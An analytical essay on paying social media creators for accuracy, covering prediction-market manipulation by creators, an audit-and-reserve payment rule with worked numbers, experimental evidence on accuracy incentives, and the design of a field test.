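After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, the Republican lead shrank as officials counted later votes, which often happens in California. Some creators paid by Kalshi suggested that this was fraud. Pearl's *Kalshi Asks Influencers to Take Down Sponsored Conspiracy Posts* (2026) reports that Kalshi asked them to delete the posts, while similar posts sponsored by Polymarket stayed up. *Hedging Their Bets* (2026), by the campaign group Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, argues that both companies pay prominent far-right commentators who also spread false claims about elections.

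Being paid doesn't always make someone a promoter. Crane and Strumpf note that the forecaster Nate Silver was a paid adviser to Polymarket in 2024 when he wrote that its users had become more pro-Trump, and he later said that market prices "can get a little carried away". But Silver was selling advice, while the people in the videos were selling an impression of easy winnings. An accurate video about typical results would have been a worse advertisement.

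X's accuracy rule also doesn't cover sponsorships. When a note is displayed on a post, X cancels its own payment for the post, but the creator keeps the sponsor's fee. If a creator gets $25 from X and several hundred dollars from a market company, losing the $25 hardly matters. To reward accuracy, a platform needs to apply the same penalty to paid promotions, either by holding part of the fee or by charging the advertiser.

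### A creator who holds a position

Even without a sponsor, a creator who has bet on a claim can profit from spreading it when it is false. Take the $100 market again, and suppose a creator:

1. buys contracts on the minister's resignation, moving the price from 50% to 60%, for $22.31
2. posts an invented story that she has already packed up her office
3. waits while followers bet and push the price to 80%
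4. sells everything for $31.02

The creator makes $8.71 whether or not the minister resigns. If she stays, the followers lose the $69.31 they spent. The creator still collects engagement pay on the fabricated post, so the total profit rises from $24.90 to $33.61. A market ten times as large would yield ten times the trading profit if followers moved the price by the same amount. Adding a market to a platform can therefore reward fabrication more than engagement pay alone does.

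Defenders of markets argue that informed traders will correct a manipulated price because they can profit at the manipulator's expense. Dai and colleagues summarise theory and laboratory experiments that support this, along with historical attempts at manipulation whose effects soon faded. But that research mostly concerns elections and other markets that many people watch. In the $100 market, someone who moves a wrong price of 60% back to the correct 40% earns $8.11 on average, which pays for about 24 minutes of work at $20 an hour. If discovering that the story is invented takes longer than that, correcting the price isn't worthwhile. This may explain why the pushes on Manifold lasted so long.

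Disclosure would help readers judge a creator's motives. In 2024 the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that Polymarket's high prices for Trump were probably manipulation, then withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive came out. An anonymous trader now reportedly holds about a quarter of the Polymarket bets on a Netanyahu victory, according to Israelinfo's *«Гаарец»: кто накачивает ставки на победу Нетаньяху на Polymarket*, which summarises a *Haaretz* investigation. Outsiders can't tell whether this trader is well informed or wants to influence the headlines.

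A disclosed position can also make a false post more convincing, as paid warrants did in Nichols's second experiment. The label should therefore say that the creator profits if readers believe the claim, and should not present the position as a sign of confidence. Disclosure is also hard to enforce. Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so a platform could check the account that a creator declares, but not any undeclared ones.

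Trading bans are simpler. The platform could forbid creators to trade in any market about a subject they post on, as many financial newspapers do with shares. A milder rule would let creators buy contracts but make them hold them until the event. In the example, a creator who thinks the resignation is only 10% likely would lose $18.26 on average from the trade. That creator would do better not to trade, which removes the extra reward and leaves the original $24.90. The holding rule also wouldn't stop creators who can affect the outcome, such as one who bets that a small bank will fail and then starts a rumour that causes a run on it. Only a complete ban would work for those markets.

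Neither rule restricts other people's bets, which were the source of the threats against Fabian. Limiting how much anyone can stake would reduce that pressure, but it would also keep out the well-funded traders who correct prices. PredictIt had an $850 limit, and its 2024 forecasts were less accurate than those of each of the four markets without one. A platform that opens its own markets should probably still limit stakes and accept less accurate prices. It can use those prices to decide which posts reviewers check first, since a mistake there costs one $10 audit and nobody's income depends on the last trade.

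## Put a payment rule together and test it

The running example has enough numbers to build a complete rule. An accurate post costs $40, a fabricated one costs $0.10, and either earns $25 from 100,000 impressions. The rule works like this:

1. A post with a checkable claim earns engagement pay, but the platform holds the money for two weeks after each fortnight ends.
2. At the end of the fortnight, the platform picks one in ten of these posts at random, and a reviewer checks them. Reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, whether the post is accurate or fabricated.
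3. If the reviewer finds the claim false, the creator loses the post's pay and a further amount, L, from the reserve.
4. If the reviewer clears the post, the creator gets a bonus, B, on top of the pay.

Posts on news, health and finance that make no checkable claim earn a tenth of the normal rate, as suggested earlier, so that vague writing isn't profitable.

### Two equations for two amounts

Let R be the engagement pay, C and c the costs of an accurate and a fabricated post, a the audit rate and e the reviewers' error rate. Let S = R + L be everything a creator loses when a post fails. Both kinds of post break even when:

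accurate: R + a[(1 − e)B − eS] − C = 0

fabricated: R + a[eB − (1 − e)S] − c = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes R:

B + S = (C − c) / (a(1 − 2e)) = 39.90 / 0.09 = $443.33

Adding them gives:

B − S = (C + c − 2R) / a = −9.90 / 0.10 = −$99

So B is $172.17 and S is $271.17, which makes L $246.17. The difference in cost between the two posts sets the total of reward and loss, and engagement pay determines how that total is split. The more a post earns from views, the larger the loss's share must be.

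At exactly these amounts, a creator has no financial reason to prefer accuracy, because both posts break even on average. Rounding up to L = $250 and B = $200 gives the accurate post an average profit of $2.63 and the fabricated one an average loss of $0.23.

Luck still matters a great deal. With the unrounded amounts, a careful writer with 40 posts a fortnight breaks even on average, but the standard deviation of the fortnightly result is $344 if each post has a separate one-in-ten chance of an audit. Auditing exactly four of the 40 posts reduces it to $193. Even then, the writer has a 19% chance each fortnight of losing at least $271 to a reviewer's mistake.

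An appeal to a second, independent reviewer would cut that chance to about 1%. Fabricators would appeal too, and the second reviewer would wrongly clear one in 20 of them, so the platform would have to raise the rounded L by about $23.

### What the audits cost and who pays

If an audit costs $10, auditing adds an average of $1 per post. The platform also pays the creator an average of $40 for an accurate post, so it spends $41, compared with $25 under engagement pay alone.

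The extra $16 could come from the platform's commission. At the 45% commission mentioned earlier, a post that pays its creator $25 leaves the platform with $20.45, which covers the $16. At 30%, the platform keeps $10.71 and loses money on every accurate post. Advertisers could pay instead, through a surcharge of 16 cents per 1,000 impressions.

A platform that has been paying many fabricators might not need either. If about two in five of its paid posts were fabricated and the rule eliminated them all, the savings would cover the extra cost of the accurate ones. The platform would lose the advertising income from the fabricated posts, though, unless viewers watched something else on the platform instead.

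Fines can pay the reviewers as long as at least 4% of audited posts are fabricated. If the rule works, that share will fall, and so will the revenue from fines. Keeping the fines would also give the platform a reason to find posts false, so it should put them into the bonus fund. Weibo also avoids this conflict of interest by transferring revenue to correctors, as Lin and colleagues describe, but somebody still has to pay for the audits that find nothing wrong.

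### Change one thing at a time

The table solves the same two equations again after changing the assumptions.

| Situation | Loss from reserve (L) | Bonus (B) | Reviewing cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | $246 | $172 | $1 |
| The fabricated post gets twice the reach | $485 | $185 | $1 |
| Reviewers check every post | $2 | $17 | $10 |
| AI checks every post for $0.50 and is wrong 20% of the time | $13 | $28 | $0.50 |
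| Both posts get only 10,000 impressions | $44 | $397 | $1 |

If reach doubled to 200,000 impressions and the platform kept the original amounts, a fabricated post would make $22.63 on average. Either doubling everyone's reserve or auditing 18% of the posts that earn $50 would stop this. An accurate post at that reach already covers its costs, so the platform could drop its bonus.

**New accounts.** The penalty works only if the platform can collect it. A fabricated post on a new account with no reserve still makes $23.39. A reserve of $246 is too little for a busy account, as with the single account-wide reserve discussed earlier. An account with 40 posts a fortnight needs $246 for each of the four audits it could fail, or $985, which is almost a fortnight's engagement pay. If the platform requires at least $246 for every ten posts, creators can't reduce the deposit by spreading their posts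 over more accounts.

**Cheaper audits.** Having an AI check every post almost removes the need for a reserve, even if the AI is much less reliable than a person. But the calculation assumes the AI's mistakes are random, and a fabricator can run drafts past a similar AI until one passes. If this raised the pass rate to 60%, a fabricated post would make $26.60, more than it makes under engagement pay alone. People would therefore have to keep auditing a random sample of the posts the AI cleared.

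AI can also make accurate posts cheaper to produce. If it halved the research cost to $20, the accurate post would need no bonus, and an L of $237 would be enough to stop fabrication.

A small creator's post with 10,000 impressions earns $2.50, so a fabricator has little to gain and a small reserve is enough to deter fabrication. Without a bonus, L would be only $23. Paying small creators to do research is expensive by comparison, because the platform would have to pay $40 for a post that 10,000 people saw just for an accurate one to break even.

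### A bounty for new creators

A trial period can take the place of a deposit. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, models a platform that guarantees each newcomer q impressions and pays a one-off bounty if at least s of them succeed, for example because the viewer watches to the end. Newcomers who pass also get H further impressions. If μ is the chance that an impression succeeds, P(μ) the chance of passing, P′(μ) how fast that chance rises with μ, and α the creator's share of revenue, the right bounty is:

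bounty = (1 − α) × [q + H·P(μ) + μ·H·P′(μ)] / P′(μ)

The bounty makes up for the creator getting only part of the value of better work. Dividing by P′ makes the bounty smallest when a small improvement greatly raises the chance of passing. Suppose q is 10, H is 20, α is one half and the platform wants creators to reach a success rate of 30%. If the bar is three successes, the bounty is worth about seven successful impressions. If the bar is eight, hardly anyone at that level passes, so the bounty has to be worth 133 successful impressions.

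Nguyen also proves that the platform should give the guaranteed impressions as early as possible, since creators value early rewards more and the timing doesn't change the chance of passing.

This bounty rewards engagement, and the model assumes that creators can't fake success. A platform that wants accuracy could count cleared audits instead. Suppose it reviews a newcomer's first ten posts, holds all the pay, and makes one payment of $405 if at least eight pass. With the same 5% error rate:

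- A writer with ten accurate posts passes 99% of the time and recovers the $400 spent on them.
- Someone with two fabricated posts among the ten saves $80, but passes only 69% of the time and so loses about $120 on average.
- Someone with ten fabricated posts has practically no chance, and reviewers can stop at the third failure.

The platform spends about $500 per honest newcomer, including $100 for reviewers, compared with $250 under engagement pay. It can hold $246 of the payment as the creator's first reserve. Newcomers pay no deposit, but they must finance $400 of work before they earn anything.

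### Reach as a second form of pay

Platforms also give creators reach, which creators can sell elsewhere. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) cites a projection that US creators will get 59% of their 2026 social media revenue from sponsored content, 24.4% from platform payouts and 8.2% from affiliate marketing.

In the running example, a creator with the average mix who gets $25 from the platform makes another $77 elsewhere. The accurate and fabricated posts are then both profitable without a bonus, and cancelling the platform's payment takes away only about a quarter of the income. To stop fabrication with the same audits, L would have to be about $1,050.

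Few creators could deposit that much for each possible failure, but the platform could impose a similar loss by reducing their reach. If a creator's outside income is proportional to views, halving the reach of their next 21 posts would cost them about $1,075. Like a suspension, this penalty deters only people who can't easily open another account.

The platform can also replace part of the bonus with extra reach. At the average mix, 168,000 extra impressions are worth $172 to a creator, and the platform pays only $42 of that. The safest post to promote is the one that has just passed its audit, because promoting the whole account would also spread unchecked posts. Waiting for the audit works for a guide to hospital waiting lists, but a news report would be out of date by then. Creators couldn't get this reach just by having money, whereas Barbosa and colleagues would give more visibility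 to posts with larger bonds.

Chen and colleagues work out when a platform should reward creators with exposure and when it should add cash. In their model, creators differ in ability, and both attention and money encourage them to work harder. Under a mild condition, each subject has a cutoff below which the platform motivates creators only with exposure. Above it, the platform holds exposure fixed and adds cash, because further views would be a less efficient reward. When advertising becomes more profitable, the platform uses more cash and shows people fewer posts they don't want to see.

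This suggests rewarding small accurate creators with more views instead of a $397 bonus. But "quality" in the model is whatever viewers value, so a platform that rewarded it could give a well-made false story more reach. The platform would have to base the extra views on audits.

### What accuracy payments have done in experiments

Researchers have paid people to be accurate in several experiments, and the results depend on whether participants could find out the truth. In four experiments in 2023, psychologists asked 3,364 Americans to judge political headlines. In the first, with 462 people, a bonus of up to $1 raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 correct answers out of 16. The bonus mainly made people more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party.

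The second experiment, with 998 people, is more relevant to a platform that adds an accuracy bonus to engagement pay. Each person's score was the number of true headlines they believed minus the number of false ones. People scored 2.0 without a bonus and 3.0 with an accuracy bonus. Another group, paid both for accuracy and for predicting which stories their own party would like, scored 2.4, which was not significantly different from the score without a bonus. The accuracy bonus didn't reliably make people choose better stories to share.

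The bonus may have helped because people already half knew the answers. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* used 20 obscure findings from academic journals, half of them altered to be false. In the first study, 350 crowd workers received either a flat $1.50 or $1.50 plus $0.10 for each message they classified correctly. The paper concluded that partisan belief in unfamiliar false claims is resistant to such bonuses.

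In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, people without help were right 56% of the time. A bonus for correct answers improved accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.6%, while letting people check the facts improved it by 18.5%. This is consistent with the reasoning behind the $172 bonus, which has to cover two hours of research.

A platform could also pay for the research directly. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) offered some participants $1 for each picture-based news post they judged correctly, and others $1 for each post they checked with a reverse image search. It found that incentives improved both judgment and checking. Paying for checking would be risky on a platform, because someone could use an AI tool to fabricate a convincing list of searches and sources for a few cents.

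### Rewards that change what people share

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, tested whether rewards have a lasting effect. Their 601 participants decided whether to share each of 80 headlines. One group earned five points each time they shared a true headline or skipped a false one. A second group earned points for the opposite, and a third earned nothing. Everyone then made 16 more choices without rewards.

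| Group | True / false headlines shared, first 80 | True / false headlines shared, last 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy | 72% / 26% | 66% / 24% |
| No reward | 45% / 19% | 40% / 24% |
| Rewarded for misinformation | 48% / 43% | 54% / 33% |

After the points stopped, the group rewarded for accuracy continued to share more true headlines than the group with no reward, but it shared false ones just as often. That is still useful to a platform, which would rather not lose activity. The incentive was also small. Everyone was told they had won 345 points, which entered them in a lottery for $20.

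The paper's other results need some caution. Its second study tested whether judging accuracy first made people share more carefully. Clearer Thinking's *Report #12* tried to reproduce that study from the original data and code and found many problems. The replication didn't cover the reward experiment.

Social signals can have a similar effect without money. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation* (Globig, Holtz and Sharot, 2023) tested "trust" and "distrust" buttons in six experiments with 951 people. In the first, 106 people's use of these buttons separated true posts from false ones better than their use of "like" and "dislike" did. Other participants then chose which posts to share and saw how many reactions each one received.

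In an experiment with 288 people, those who saw trust or distrust counts shared true posts 18 percentage points more often than false ones. The gap was about 8 points for people who saw likes or dislikes and for those who saw no reactions. A second experiment, with 391 people, used posts that both parties trusted about equally. The gaps were 10 points with trust or distrust counts, 4 with likes or dislikes and 1 with no reactions. People in the trust group also shared the most posts overall. The reactions shown in the second experiment came from the first, although participants thought they were live.

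In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) review their own newer, unpublished experiments, in which trust feedback worked better after 80 posts than after 16. They acknowledge that most tests have been controlled studies and that no major platform has adopted a trust button. They cite Reddit's growth as real-world support because its users vote posts up or down. But Reddit differs from other platforms in many ways, so its growth is weak evidence for trust buttons.

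In these experiments, a "trust" click earned nobody any money. If creators' pay depended on it, they would ask their followers to click and buy clicks from others, and the clicks could quickly stop reflecting accuracy. It would be safer to use trust counts as a public signal and keep pay tied to audits.

Nearly all of this research concerns judging or sharing other people's headlines. Participants never had to choose between spending $40 to research an article and ten cents to make one up, and they couldn't open a second account or move to another platform. The Kenyan writers wrote their own articles, but nobody measured how many were true.

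### Design a field test

A platform could fill this gap by randomly assigning creators to engagement pay or the new rule. It should randomise people rather than accounts, using payment and identity details to link accounts with the same owner. Otherwise a creator could put accurate posts on the audited account and fabricated ones on another.

Asking for volunteers would also bias the comparison, because creators who expect to pass audits would be the most eager to join. It is better to start with new applicants, who have to accept the platform's terms anyway. Both groups should earn a fixed rate per view, because if they shared one pot, any gain for one group would reduce the other's pay.

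With enough creators, the platform could add a group that faces penalties without bonuses and another that gets bonuses without penalties. The AI search experiments described earlier suggest that neither works well alone, but people may respond differently.

Reviewers should check posts from all groups without knowing which is which. Their checks should be separate from the audits that affect pay, so that a creator who has learned to satisfy the usual auditors doesn't appear to have become more accurate. Reviewers' mistakes also distort the result. With a 5% error rate, the real share of false posts is:

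(share that failed − 0.05) / 0.90

If 10% of posts are false, reviewers fail 14%, because they also fail some accurate posts. If the rule cuts the share of false posts to 7%, they fail 11.3%. Detecting that change reliably would take about 2,400 checks per group if each post's accuracy were independent of the others. But a creator who has published one false post is more likely to publish another. With four checks per creator and a correlation of 0.3 between posts by the same creator, each group needs about 4,500 checks and 1,130 creators. At $10 a check, measuring two groups would cost $90,000, not including creators' pay.

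The test should run for at least six months because early results can be misleading. The effects of the new pay rules on Weibo and in Kenya weakened over time. Creators also need time to lose a reserve, hear about other people's penalties and try to get around the rule.

The test needs to track how many people leave the platform as closely as it tracks falsehood. In *The spread of (mis)information*, Hirshleifer, Naseem and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment on a social media platform in Pakistan during the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared ordinary moderation, which acts after publication, with two systems that checked posts beforehand and either blocked misinformation or rebutted it. Daily users fell by 19%. The payment rule lets posts appear immediately and delays only the money, so ordinary users would have less reason to leave, but creators might have more.

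The platform should count every creator in the group they were assigned to, including those who quit. If it counted only those who stayed, a rule that drove away all of the fabricators and half of the honest writers would look like a complete success.

It should also publish its conditions for failure before the test starts, so that nobody can choose a flattering measure afterwards. For a platform where 10% of paid posts are false, they might be:

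| What to measure | How to measure it | The rule fails if |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | Separate blind checks, corrected for reviewers' errors | The share falls by less than 3 points |
| Volume | Accurate posts per assigned creator, counting zero for those who quit | It falls by more than 10% |
| Vague writing | Share of posts with a checkable claim | It falls by more than 5 points |
| Exit | Creators who stop posting, by the accuracy of their posts before the test | Accurate creators leave at a rate more than 5 points above the engagement pay group's |
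| Topic choice | Share of posts on subjects reviewers can't easily check | It rises by more than 5 points |
| Moves elsewhere | Linked accounts, plus creators' public profiles on other platforms | False posts per person across all of them don't fall |

Each comparison is with the group paid for engagement over the same months. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, so a platform that depends on local news might accept no fall in volume. New applicants have no earlier posts, so the platform would have to check a few weeks of their work before assigning them to a group.

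The last row will be the hardest to measure, because the platform can link accounts on its own site but has to rely on public profiles elsewhere. A creator who moves fabricated posts to a rival site under another name would look like a success in every other row. The platform could partly check for this by searching other sites for copies of stories that failed its audits.
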